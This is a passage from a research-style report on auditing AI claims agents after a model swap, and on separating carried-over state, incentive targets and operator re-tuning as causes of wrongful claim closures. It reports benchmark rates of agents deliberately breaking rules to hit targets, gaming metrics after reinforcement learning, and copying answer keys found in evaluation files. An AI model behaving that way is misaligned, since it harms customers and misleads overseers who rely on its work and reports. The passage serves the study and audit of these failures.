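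Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The researchers also ran older models from nine product families on the same scenarios. Each of these comparisons is a swap with fixed targets, no carried-over state from the old model and no re-tuning:

| Old model → new model | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|
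| Kimi K2 0905 → K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Across the nine model families, the misconduct rate rose in four and fell in five, but only the rises for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. The Kimi result shows that misconduct can persist at almost the same rate when the models have only the task and the target in common, which supports blaming the target. But the Claude models faced the same targets and almost never broke the rules, so the targets did not make misconduct inevitable. Successive models from one supplier may also share training that makes them prone to the same fault.

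The scenarios are synthetic, and AI judges scored the runs without human verification, so Li and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as rates of misconduct in real workplaces.

The way a prompt describes the job may also matter. In two scenarios, agents analyzed experimental data and checked whether it met statistical thresholds. Misconduct occurred in 66.7% of runs when the stated purpose was a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was an application to renew a research grant. The scenarios also differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that operators should record edits to the agent's role as carefully as edits to its rules.

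### When the target came from the old model

Sometimes re-tuning brings the misconduct back because the target came from the old model. The target is then carried-over state, so the misconduct's persistence is much weaker evidence of how the organization's incentives would affect a new model.

Suppose the operators test the new model on 200 valid claims, using the old model's decisions as the answer key. The old model wrongly closed 12 of them. If the new model decides all 200 correctly, it matches the key on 188 and scores 94%. If the pass mark is 97%, it can differ from the key on at most 6 claims, so the operators have to make it repeat at least 6 of the wrong closures to pass. If every test must pass, as at Tursio, they have to make it repeat all 12.

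Management never asked for those closures, and the operators may think the edits fix errors. Wahi mentions a real incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. When labels are wrong, a rule that produces the right decision looks like the cause of a failure.

Some migration tools explicitly aim to reproduce the old model's behavior. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool from Adobe for comparing two models' outputs and editing the prompt. In the paper's example, an engineer refines a prompt written for GPT-3.5-turbo until Llama 3 8B behaves comparably. This is useful when the old model behaved well, but if it had drifted, the engineer would reproduce the drift.

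The ten-day threshold raises the same problem if somebody copied it from the old model's median. The origin isn't always clear-cut. Management may have asked for a service "no slower than last year", in which case the demand for speed is its own but the number comes from the old model. The office can separate the two possibilities by changing where the target comes from while still rewarding speed:

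| Evidence | The metric rewards the misconduct | The target came from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the ten-day figure | Management chose it independently | Somebody took it from the old model's results |
| Operators tune again to a threshold that careful adjusters can meet | Wrong closures return | Wrong closures stay low |
| Repair | Change what the office rewards | Replace the threshold or the answer key |

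The office can check a suspect answer key without any new tuning. Human adjusters decide the 200 claims again under the written rule, and the office rescores every saved version of the prompt against their decisions. If a version that the operators rejected now scores highest, the old key was favoring prompts that reproduced the old model's mistakes.

The answer key should also be stored where the agent cannot read it. In early tests described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could find the answers in files that included the outputs of previous evaluations. A claims agent that can open the old test results could copy the old model's decisions without help from operators.

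### Training on the old model's logs

Operators can also fine-tune the new model by training it further on examples of the work. The old model's logs are a convenient source, since they already contain thousands of claims with decisions and letters. But they also include claims that the old model wrongly closed on day nine, and the new model will learn to do the same.

Training only on "successful" claims does not solve this. If the office selects claims that closed within ten days without a complaint, it applies the same filter as the job that fills the precedent file, and that filter let in many wrong closures. El and Zou's basic training method similarly keeps the outputs the audience preferred and discards the rest.

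Training the new model on the logs changes the model itself, so the effect remains even if the office deletes the logs and runs the model with a fresh prompt and an empty memory. The office therefore needs to keep access to the version from before the training.

Removing every visible mistake from the logs might not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a trait, such as a liking for owls, write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. They did not see the effect when the two models had been trained from different base models.

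This hidden route is therefore unlikely if the insurer switches to a model with a different base, but that model can still learn hasty closures plainly visible in the logs. If both models come from one supplier, they may share a base, and the supplier may not disclose whether they do. The safest training examples are claims that human adjusters have decided, with letters that staff wrote themselves.

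Reinforcement learning, which trains the new model by rewarding results, avoids copying the old model but can teach new ways to game a metric. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained further with reinforcement learning. On a benchmark that gave the models chances to cheat, the exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The survey calls this result suggestive because it covers one model family under one test protocol.

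### What to log

The first entry in the log should be the new model's misbehavior rate before anyone changes anything. Tursio and Verint both test and adapt prompts before release. If an office does the same, customers only deal with the new model after its prompts have been adapted, so a weekly count of wrong closures in live work won't show performance falling and then recovering. The office has to measure the starting rate on copies of past claims.

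After that, every change needs an entry, whether operators edited the prompt, a setting, a tool or the training data. For the claims office's three edits from the earlier example, an invented log might look like this:

| Week | Change | Reason | Median days to closure | Wrong closures per 100 valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Starting measurement | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | Shortened the wait between reminders | Median above target | 19 → 14 | 1 → 3 |
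| 4 | Added a line about being decisive | Median above target | 14 → 12 | 3 → 4 |
| 6 | Turned off email search | Slow responses | 12 → 10 | 4 → 6 |

Each change looks minor and has an ordinary business reason. Without the last column, the log would seem to show six weeks of steady improvement.

One week's claims will rarely be enough to fill in that column reliably. By the standard calculation, the office needs about 770 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a wrong-closure rate of 1% from one of 3%. So it should save a complete copy of each version and run them all on the same large set of past claims. The set should include some claims that operators never use for tuning, because a version can improve on familiar cases and do worse on others.

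The log should include rejected versions too, with their scores. An auditor who sees only the final prompt cannot tell whether it was the operators' first attempt or their twentieth, and the selection calculation depends on the number of attempts. The log should also name any optimizer or AI judge that the operators used.

*EvalSafetyGap* lists what a report on metric gaming should state, including the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behavior continues after someone closes the loophole. The list applies here too. For the claims office, the exploit rule would be a written definition of a wrong closure, which should stay the same throughout the log.

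Few organizations seem to keep records of this re-tuning. Dixit and colleagues interviewed researchers and engineers about model migrations and found that one of the main problems was a lack of systematic tracking of the effects of prompt edits. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which developers left 78% of prompt changes undocumented.

Operators should write down the reason when they make the change, in enough detail to show what they were trying to match. A note such as "Median above the ten-day target" shows that they were tuning to the speed metric. If the note is "The old model closed this claim and the new one didn't", they were tuning to the old model's decisions, and somebody should check whether those decisions were right.

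## Designing a swap that separates the possible causes

Removing lines from a prompt or entries from a memory store tests one kind of carried-over state at a time. To compare carryover with the effects of the targets and of re-tuning, the claims office has to plan the swap as an experiment in which several versions of the agent work on copies of the same claims.

### Defining the effects

The rate of wrong closures depends on the model M, the state Σ around it, the targets T, and U, the re-tuning that operators have done since the swap:

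r(M, Σ, T, U).

U is 0 if nobody has changed the agent since the swap, and 1 if the operators have re-tuned it as they normally would.

An ordinary swap compares

r(M_old, Σ_old, T, 0) with r(M_new, Σ_old, T, 0).

Only the model differs. If the rate stays the same, the auditors learn that changing the model made no difference while the old state was in place, but nothing about the other three. If the operators re-tune the new model before the auditors count again, U changes too, and the comparison mixes two changes.

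Each of the other effects needs a comparison in which only that input changes:

carryover effect = r(M_new, Σ_old, T, 0) − r(M_new, Σ_clean, T, 0)

target effect = r(M_new, Σ_clean, T, 0) − r(M_new, Σ_clean, T′, 0)

re-tuning effect = r(M_new, Σ_clean, T, 1) − r(M_new, Σ_clean, T, 0)

As before, Σ_clean is the rebuilt state, and running a model on it is a clean start. T′ is a different set of targets.

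Statisticians define carryover in much the same way for studies in which people receive two treatments in turn. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) defines it as a person's outcome after both treatments minus the outcome they would have had with only the second. Researchers can't observe the second-only outcome, because every participant has already had the first treatment. An AI agent is easier to study because an office can run the new model on state that the old model never touched.

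The closest precedent with language models is Goyal and Ray's exchange of memory stores. The same model read both the inherited store and its own, so the model's general ability could not explain the difference in results.

The effects of the model and the state may not simply add together. Suppose the old model wrongly closes 11 in 100 test claims with its own state and 10 in 100 from a clean start, while the new model wrongly closes 11 with the old state and 4 from a clean start. Changing the model then makes no difference with the old state, but reduces the error rate by six percentage points from a clean start. A claim about the effect of the model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting state.

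### Seven versions of the agent

Each version is one arm of the experiment. "Frozen" means that nobody edits the prompt, tools, settings or training once the arm begins.

| Arm | Model | State | Targets | Re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Old | Current | Frozen |
| B | New | Old | Current | Frozen |
| C | New | Clean start | Current | Frozen |
| D | New | Clean start | Changed | Frozen |
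| E | Old | Clean start | Current | Frozen |
| F | New | Clean start | Current | Normal |
| G | New | Clean start | Current, with metrics cleared of the old model's outputs | Normal |

The carryover effect is B − C, the target effect is C − D, and the re-tuning effect is F − C.

Arm A records how the agent behaved before the swap. The office should run it twice, the second time in a fresh session, as Kang and colleagues did, to measure the noise. If the two runs differ by two points, a two-point difference between other arms may be only noise. Both runs must use the same claims, and the software must not reuse stored responses, which would make the noise look like zero. Goyal and Ray found that fault in their own setup before their main runs.

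Arm B is the ordinary swap, except that the operators may not touch it. Arm C replaces the old state and keeps everything else.

In arm D, the office could replace the ten-day target with one for correct decisions under the written rule. The agent would still have a stated goal, and the prompt would keep roughly the same shape. But while re-tuning is frozen, a target can affect the agent only through what the model reads. The target's pressure on operators doesn't appear until arm F. To measure the target's whole effect, the office would need an eighth arm with changed targets and normal re-tuning.

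Arm E shows whether the old model still misbehaves without its accumulated state. The model may also return to faults that operators had corrected, such as asking four times for the same receipt, so the auditors should record why each closure was wrong. The office has to finish arms A and E before the supplier withdraws the old model.

In arm F, operators work on a copy of C with their usual deadlines and reviews, log every change, and stop when they normally would. A different team does the same in arm G, because the F team would probably repeat its edits. The office still rewards speed in G, but human adjusters have decided the test claims again and set a threshold that they can meet under the written rule. If F has a higher rate than G, matching the old model's outputs probably caused some of the wrong closures.

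The auditors must use the same written definition of a wrong closure in every arm, including G, where only the operators' metrics change. Ideally, they shouldn't know which arm a decision came from.

Few offices will pay for all seven. An office that can afford only two should run B and C. Both use the same model under the same targets with no re-tuning, so the difference between them estimates the carryover effect directly. Both can also be run after the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Running A and B would only repeat the ordinary swap. The third choice is F, since the operators will re-tune the agent anyway and the extra work is mostly record-keeping.

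### What makes a clean start valid

The clean start in arm C must still state the current targets, in management's own wording. If the person who rewrites the prompt leaves out the ten-day target, wrong closures may fall because nobody is asking for speed anymore, and the office will blame the old state for errors that the target caused. Arm C must also keep the written rules, just as Kang and colleagues kept the task's role and rules when they removed the added text. The ten-day target stays in C even if somebody copied the figure from the old model's results, and it changes only in G.

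Someone who has never run the agent should write the new prompt, given only the charter, the written rules, the current targets and the technical descriptions of the tools. The operators have watched the old model close claims on day nine for a year or more and may now think of that as normal. They can write the same habit into the new files even if they never open the old ones.

This person also shouldn't know what the auditors found. Someone who has heard about the emailed invoices will naturally write "Always search the customer's email." That line would be good in the final product, but it spoils the comparison because the wrong-closure rate in C would fall due to a new correction, and the office would count the whole fall as carryover.

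Whether to keep each tool setting depends on why it was chosen. If the security department turned off email search before the organization adopted the old model, it should stay off in both B and C. If an operator turned it off because the old model was slow with it, the setting is carried-over state, and the writer should choose it again from the rules and the tool's description.

A clean-start agent also lacks the useful knowledge in the old store, such as which plumbing firm sends its invoices late, and the resulting errors would make the old state look better than it is. Letting the new model handle a batch of older claims, separate from the test claims, and write its own notes could reduce this gap. Choi and colleagues similarly used a self-built history as their baseline. But the ten-day target would still apply while the model writes its notes, so they would include any hasty habits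 it develops on its own. Precedents decided by human adjusters are probably the better choice for the claims office because they avoid this problem.

Before anyone counts wrong closures, the office should check that arm C works at all:

- The request logs contain no text from the old prompt, notes or precedent file.
- The agent can open the forms, send letters and record decisions.
- It pays a simple claim with complete documents.
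- It closes a claim that the written rule says to close.

Repairs at this stage are fine if they use claims outside the test set and are logged. After that, the arm does not change.

Before it sees any results, the office should also write down its comparisons, its definition of a wrong closure and its reasons for excluding a claim. Goyal and Ray saved their planned tests in a digitally signed version of the study files. They then ran a different statistical test, reported the change, and later ran the planned test, which gave the same decisions. Without the saved plan, readers would have had no way to know about the change.

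### Recorded claims or live work

All seven arms can run on copies of past claims. This is safer than live work because no customer loses a payment because of arm B. It also makes the comparison more precise, since every version of the agent handles the same burst-pipe claim with the same dates and documents, and the office can restore the starting state before each claim.

However, a recorded customer can't answer a question the old model never asked. For example, if the new model writes on day six to ask whether the customer has sent an invoice some other way, the file contains no reply.

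The office could stop each claim at that point and score only the agent's next decision. This is simple but misses faults that develop over several letters. Or an adjuster could play the customer, working from a short script that lists which documents the customer had on each date. The script has to be the same in every arm, because a more helpful "customer" could make one arm look better.

Re-tuning is harder to reproduce with recorded claims, because operators respond to complaints, managers' remarks and weekly figures, which somebody would have to simulate. Running arm F on recorded claims may therefore understate how much operators would change the agent in real work. A sensible compromise is to run arms A to E on recorded claims and arm F in live work, where a human adjuster must approve each closure before it takes effect. The auditors should then count the closures the agent proposed,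 since the adjuster will have stopped many of the wrong ones.

If F runs on live claims and C on recorded ones, they differ in more than re-tuning. To compare them fairly, the office should save the re-tuned version and run it on the recorded claims as well.

### Why waiting doesn't clear a document store

An office that prefers live work might wait a few months after the swap, expecting the old model's influence to fade. Medical researchers rely on this kind of fading in crossover trials, where each participant receives both treatments in turn. They leave a gap between the treatments, called a washout, so the first can wear off.

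Waiting before measuring works well when researchers know how fast the earlier effect decays. McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, describe a trial in six primary schools that compared 40 days of organic food with 40 days of conventional food. The pesticides measured had half-lives of at most 33 hours. The researchers took the first urine sample of the second period about 12 days in, when about 0.2% of the slowest-clearing pesticide would have remained.

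Technology companies use a related design, the switchback experiment, in which they turn a change on and off for a whole system. A ride-hailing company that gave a new pricing program to half the drivers in a city would affect the other half too, so it switches the entire city between the old and new programs. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) assumes that the effect of an earlier setting ends after a fixed number of periods. For surge pricing, it puts this at one or two hours, depending on city size.

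Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, let the effect fade gradually instead. In their model, the influence of an action shrinks with the time t since it happened, at least as fast as

exp(−t / t_mix),

where t_mix is a constant that describes how quickly the system forgets. They recommend discarding the data from just after each switch. In a standard switchback, which keeps those data, halving the error can take about eight times as long an experiment. With the early data discarded, it takes a little over four times as long.

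These methods all require the effects of past events to fade. Hu and Wager note that their assumption rules out effects that persist or accumulate. In ride-hailing, a badly placed driver finishes the trip and moves on, but the search can return the March entry in the precedent file just as easily two years later. The entry's influence may grow as the monthly job adds copies of the mistake, so an office that waits six months before auditing could find more hasty precedents than it had on the day of the swap.

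Only some of the old model's influence fades with time:

| Carried-over influence | Does it fade? | How to remove it from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Histories of open claims | Yes, as the claims close | Leave out claims that were open on swap day |
| Precedents and notes | No, and copying can strengthen them | Restore a clean store before each run |
| Prompt and tool settings | No | Rebuild them from the rules |
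| Operators' habits | Slowly, if at all | Use people who never ran the old model |

McKenzie and colleagues advise against crossover designs for treatments whose effects persist, such as training that changes how clinicians practice. Researchers can't return a trained doctor to an untrained state for the second half of a trial, and operators present a similar problem.

Leaving the first month after a swap out of the audit, which medical researchers call an analytic washout, doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, a paper on trials with a single patient, this method depends on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. No washout period would be long enough to exclude carryover from the precedent file.

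Another common remedy is to vary the order of the models. Half the insurer's regional offices could switch from the old model to the new one, and the other half from the new model to the old. Averaging the two groups' results removes carryover only if it is equally large in both directions. In Ho and Min's invented trial of an opioid painkiller, patients who take the drug first suffer withdrawal when they switch to the placebo, so the drug appears to cause pain. Carryover between language models can also be unequal, as it was when Goyal and Ray's two models exchanged notes.

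A better live design has four groups, as *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) recommends for tests on website users. For regional offices it would look like this:

| Offices | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Old model | Old model |
| Group 2 | New model | New model |
| Group 3 | Old model | New model |
| Group 4 | New model | Old model |

In the second period, groups 2 and 3 both use the new model, but only group 3 has just worked with the old one. If the insurer assigns offices to groups at random, a higher rate of wrong closures in group 3 is evidence of carryover. Each office needs its own precedent file, or the groups will influence each other. The design measures only the carryover from one trial period. If every office starts with the same two-year-old file, the effect of that file cancels out across the four groups, so the insurer still needs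 arms B and C to measure it.

Unlike a doctor with a patient, an office can save the entire store on swap day and restore an exact copy, or a clean one, whenever a run begins. This makes waiting unnecessary for everything except people and open claims.

### How many claims each arm needs

Wrong closures are fairly rare, so small tests often miss real differences. Most of the errors occur among valid claims that lack a document on the upload form, so the office can raise the rate in its test by choosing those claims. Suppose the rate among them is 11% in arm B, 4% in arm C and 3% in arm D.

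For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent claims needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Comparison | Rates | Claims per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover effect, B and C | 11% and 4% | About 220 |
| Target effect, C and D | 4% and 3% | About 5,300 |

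A mid-sized insurer can probably find 220 suitable claims but may not be able to find 5,300. With the smaller number, it can detect a large carryover effect but will learn very little about a small target effect. With 220 claims in each arm, the 95% interval around the one-point difference between C and D would run from about −2.4 to +4.4 points. The office should report that interval and not claim that the target had no effect.

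Testing several effects at once requires more claims. If the office divides the 5% error rate equally among three comparisons, the number needed rises from 220 to about 290.

Using the same claims in both arms reduces the number of claims needed. Suppose that 8% of claims go wrong only in arm B, 1% only in arm C, and 3% in both. The error rates are still 11% and 4%, but a test that compares the two decisions on each claim needs only about 140 claims. The size of the reduction depends on how often the arms fail on the same claims, which the office can estimate from a small pilot.

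A pilot can also reveal faults in the setup. Goyal and Ray used 12 separate histories to plan their study, and they first calculated that they would need 248. The number was high because a faulty procedure was dropping more than half of the evidence from the notes, which made the scores unstable. After they fixed it, 48 histories were enough.

The office should not use a pilot to decide whether carryover exists. With 50 claims in each arm, it would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference between 11% and 4%. In 1965 Grizzle proposed a similar approach for medical crossover trials, which was to test for carryover and use the result to decide whether to include the second period's data. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) recounts Freeman's later criticism that this procedure has low power and can produce too many false positives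 in the analysis that follows. The office should commit in advance to running arm C, whatever the pilot finds.

### Claims that share a memory

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. That assumption fails if the agent writes notes as it works. A mistaken note from the third claim can cause errors in later ones, so fifty wrong closures may all come from that one note.

The usual correction multiplies the required number of claims by

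1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of claims that share a memory and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If the office resets the memory after every 20 claims and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each arm needs about 430 claims instead of 220. If all 220 claims share one memory, they provide only as much information as about 18 independent claims. Worse, the office couldn't estimate ρ from a single memory, so it wouldn't know how misleading its count was.

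Switchback experiments have a similar problem. A company may record thousands of rides but switch the city only twenty times. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) emphasizes that the number of observations alone is not enough to judge such a test's power. Goyal and Ray followed the same principle. They asked 7,680 questions but averaged the answers within each history, which left 48 data points.

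The simplest solution for the claims office is to freeze the store, as in the memory check, and start every claim from the same saved copy. The claims then can't affect one another through the agent's memory, and 220 claims give a reliable rate for that particular store.

Testing one version is enough for arm B, because only one old state exists. For arm C, two careful people would write different clean starts. Running 220 claims on one of them gives a good estimate for that version, but a badly worded line in it could still distort the result. It is worth having two or three people write clean starts separately and comparing their rates.

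The same caution applies to re-tuning. Arm F shows what one team of operators did, and another team might have met the ten-day target without closing valid claims. To find out, the office would need several teams to re-tune the agent separately, because testing one finished agent on a thousand more claims won't show how teams differ. McKenzie and colleagues note that the standard formulas can underestimate how many groups a trial needs when that number is small. Most offices will have only one team to spare, so they should treat arms F and G as case studies and use the dated change logs to see which edits raised the rate.

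## Reading the results

After the claims office has run each arm on copies of past claims, the auditors have a wrong-closure rate for each arm. The rates in this section are invented. They refer to valid claims with no document on the upload form, where most of the mistakes happen. The larger differences between arms are assumed to be more than noise.

In each of the three cases below, the old model wrongly closes 12% of the test claims, and the new model wrongly closes 11% with the same prompt, files and settings. The auditors get only those two numbers from an ordinary swap, so they would report the same persistence in all three cases.

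| Arm | Carryover case | Target case | Re-tuning case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: old model, old state | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| B: new model, old state | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| C: new model, clean start | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| D: like C, but with changed targets | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| F: like C, but after normal re-tuning | 5% | 11% | 10% |

Before comparing the arms, the auditors should check arm A's results against what the old model did with the same claims. If the office's records show that the old model wrongly closed 20% of them and arm A's rate is very different, the test setup is missing something.

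Repeated runs can agree with one another even when the saved state they start from is incomplete. In an experiment in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated agent's state at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved files left out the position of a random-number generator. The final scores never changed, and the experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such an omission would affect an agent's behavior.

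### Three explanations for the same swap

In the carryover case, the new model's rate falls from 11% to 4% when it starts without carried-over state, which therefore accounts for seven of the eleven points. From that clean start, changing the target removes only one more point, and re-tuning adds only one, so the office should rebuild its files first.

Carried-over material can have effects this large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test of skill rather than misconduct, in which programming agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they continued from the code left by earlier repairs.

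In the target case, the clean start barely helps. C and D use the same model, files and rules, so the fall from 10% in C to 3% in D comes from the change of target. If the new model closed claims early regardless of its target, or if the rebuilt files lacked facts it needed, D's rate would be high too, so neither explains the 10%.

The size of this effect depends on how the office words the replacement target. Li and colleagues tested models on two versions of each scenario, one that ordered the agent to reach a result and one that only described the result as desirable. Of the 473 pairs in which both runs finished, 50 had a violation only under the order and 30 only under the softer wording. But GPT-5.5 broke the rules more often under the softer wording, in 25.0% of runs against 17.5% under the order. Arm D should therefore use a target that management would adopt, in the words management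 would use.

In the re-tuning case, the new model does well from a clean start until the operators edit its files, so rebuilding the files would help the insurer for only a few weeks. Arm G, in which operators tune to a speed metric cleared of the old model's outputs, helps identify the cause. If G's result is 9%, the reward for speed is probably responsible, and management has to change it. If the result is 4%, the problem was probably the old model's outputs in the metric, and a new threshold or answer key may be enough.

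Real results will often fall between these cases. Suppose C is 7%, so that carryover and the target each account for four points. With 220 claims in each arm, the 95% interval for the carryover effect runs from about −1 to +9 points. The office would need more claims before it could conclude that carryover had an effect.

Kang and colleagues suggest another way to read such numbers. They compare the new model's rate with kept state to the old model's rate with that state and to the new model's rate without it. If the new model's rate with kept state is closer to the old model's rate, the state dominates. In the carryover case, 11% is one percentage point from 12% and seven from 4%, so the state dominates. In the target case, 11% is one point from both 12% and 10%, so the comparison is a tie.

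Judging by which rate is closer can also mislead. When Gemma replaces GLM in the paper's own experiment, Gemma's compliance is 97.1% with the added text and 91.2% without it, while GLM's is 93.8%. By this test, the state dominates, because 97.1% is closer to GLM's rate than to Gemma's rate without the text. But the text had almost no effect on GLM and raised Gemma's compliance well above GLM's, so Gemma did not take over GLM's behavior. Subtracting C from B avoids this problem because both arms use the same model.

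### Where the drift began

The carryover case shows why the wrong closures continue in the new model, but not how they began. Arm E helps identify their origin by giving the old model a clean start under the current targets.

Suppose E is 11%. The old model then closes valid claims early even without its accumulated files, while the new model does so in only 4% of claims under the same conditions. The drift could easily have begun with the old model, which may have been responding badly to the ten-day target. To check that, the office would also have to run the old model from a clean start with changed targets.

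Menon and colleagues found that drift starting in an old model can pass to newer ones, but much less of it passed on in their emergency-room simulation than in their trading simulation. A high E therefore doesn't guarantee that the fault will carry over.

If E is 4%, neither model makes the mistake often from a clean start. The drift probably built up during use, perhaps after an operator's edit or because the precedent file multiplied a few early errors. Running saved versions of the prompt and files in date order could show when the rate rose. A low E doesn't rule out the old model as a cause, because a frozen test can't reproduce two years of an agent picking up its own earlier mistakes.

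The office also needs the right version of the old model. Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and others that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between versions of the same service. If the supplier has updated the old model since the drift began, E applies only to the updated version.

### When the effects don't add up

With E at 11%, the carryover case looks like this:

| | Old state | Clean start |
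|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 11% |
| New model | 11% | 4% |

Replacing the model lowers the rate by one point if the old files stay and by seven points if they are removed, so the auditors should report both figures. Either the old model or the old files alone can keep the rate high, so the insurer has to replace both. Dividing the blame between them into percentages that add up to 100 makes no sense.

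The re-tuning case is similar. Old files add seven points to the clean-start rate and re-tuning adds six, but a new model with old files and normal re-tuning would not necessarily reach 17%. With the old files, the model already closes claims quickly, so the operators would have little reason to tune it further.

The seven arms don't include the new model with its old files and the changed targets. Testing that combination would be useful because management's easiest repair might be to relax the target and leave the files alone. The target effect, C − D, applies to an agent with clean files. A rate of 10% in the added test would mean that the files keep the fault going without the speed target, while 4% would mean that either relaxing the target or cleaning the files works, at least until the operators begin to tune.

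The office should repeat these comparisons when it next changes models, because the effect of carryover can differ between models. When Khraishi and colleagues tested formatting instructions, continuing a dialogue begun by GPT-5-mini raised GPT-5-nano's success rate by about 10 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by about 6.

### How much persistence should change an auditor's mind

An office that ran only the ordinary swap can estimate how strong its evidence is. Suppose the auditors start out thinking that bad incentives and a fault in the old model are equally likely explanations. If incentives are to blame, they expect the misbehavior to survive the swap 90% of the time. If the old model is to blame, they expect this only 10% of the time, when the new model happens to have the same fault. After the misbehavior persists, the probability that incentives are to blame is

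0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%.

This is the calculation behind the auditors' confidence, and it leaves out carryover. Suppose carried-over state would reproduce the behavior by itself 60% of the time, whichever explanation is true. The behavior now disappears only if it would have disappeared anyway and carryover also fails to bring it back. The chances of persistence become

under bad incentives: 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 96%

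under a fault in the old model: 1 − 0.90 × 0.40 = 64%

and the probability that incentives are to blame falls to

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.64) = 60%.

The auditors have learned little, because persistence was likely under both explanations. The result is sensitive even to a modest chance of carryover:

| Chance that carryover alone reproduces the behavior | Probability of bad incentives after persistence |
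|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 50% |

Running the new model from a clean start removes the effects of carryover. If the wrong closures continue in that run, the probability of bad incentives rises from 60% back to 90%. If they stop, it falls to 10%. This assumes nobody has re-tuned the agent in the meantime.

The problem's disappearance after an ordinary swap is stronger evidence than its persistence. With carryover included, the probability of disappearance is 4% under bad incentives and 36% under a fault in the old model. The ratio is 9 to 1 in favor of a fault in the old model, the same as without carryover (10% against 90%), because carryover reduces both probabilities by the same factor.

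The 9-to-1 ratio holds only if carried-over state never suppresses the fault. A compensating instruction might suppress it, and inherited histories can also suppress habits. In Choi and colleagues' travel-planning task, the larger Qwen model normally referred to earlier sessions more often than the small one, but did so less often after inheriting the small model's history.

Suppose the old state reproduces the fault 60% of the time, suppresses it 20% of the time, and has no effect the rest of the time. Disappearance then has a probability of

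under bad incentives: 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 22%

under a fault in the old model: 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 38%

so the ratio drops to about 1.7 to 1, and the probability that the old model was at fault is 63% instead of 90%. A new model too weak to reproduce the fault would also make disappearance less informative, though closing a claim early takes little skill.

The starting figures of 90% and 10% depend on which new model the organization chooses. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules, while Grok 4.20 broke them in most runs under the same targets. Violations would therefore be unlikely to continue after a switch to Claude Opus 4.7, even if the targets had caused the old model's violations, and likely to continue after a switch to Grok 4.20, even if the targets had not caused them.

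Two models from the same supplier may also share a fault from training. If that raises the 10% to 40%, the probability that bad incentives explain a persistent problem is only 69% before the auditors allow for carryover, and 56% afterward.

### Clues from an ordinary swap

Sometimes the swap was unplanned and the agent's ordinary records are the only evidence. These records can suggest which explanation to test first, but, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it.

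Timing is the easiest thing to check. If the new model makes the same mistakes on its first day, before anyone has edited anything, re-tuning can't have caused them. This fits carryover, but the mistakes could also have come from the ten-day target, which was already in the prompt, or from the new model's training.

A later start fits re-tuning, especially if it follows an edit. However, a claim that arrives on the day of the swap won't reach day nine until nine days later, so a short delay may only reflect the claim's age. Pressure can also build up within a task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that begin to reinterpret safety rules as their options run out and the stakes rise, without any change to their instructions. Comparing claims of the same age helps account for the delay, and the dated change log helps show whether the instructions changed.

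The agent may also cite an old document, such as the March precedent, when it explains a closure. The citation is not direct evidence that the document influenced the decision, because a model can reach a decision first and find a source afterward. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct even though the document had no influence on the answer.

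Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations change. They took four words from a model's answer, pasted them into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

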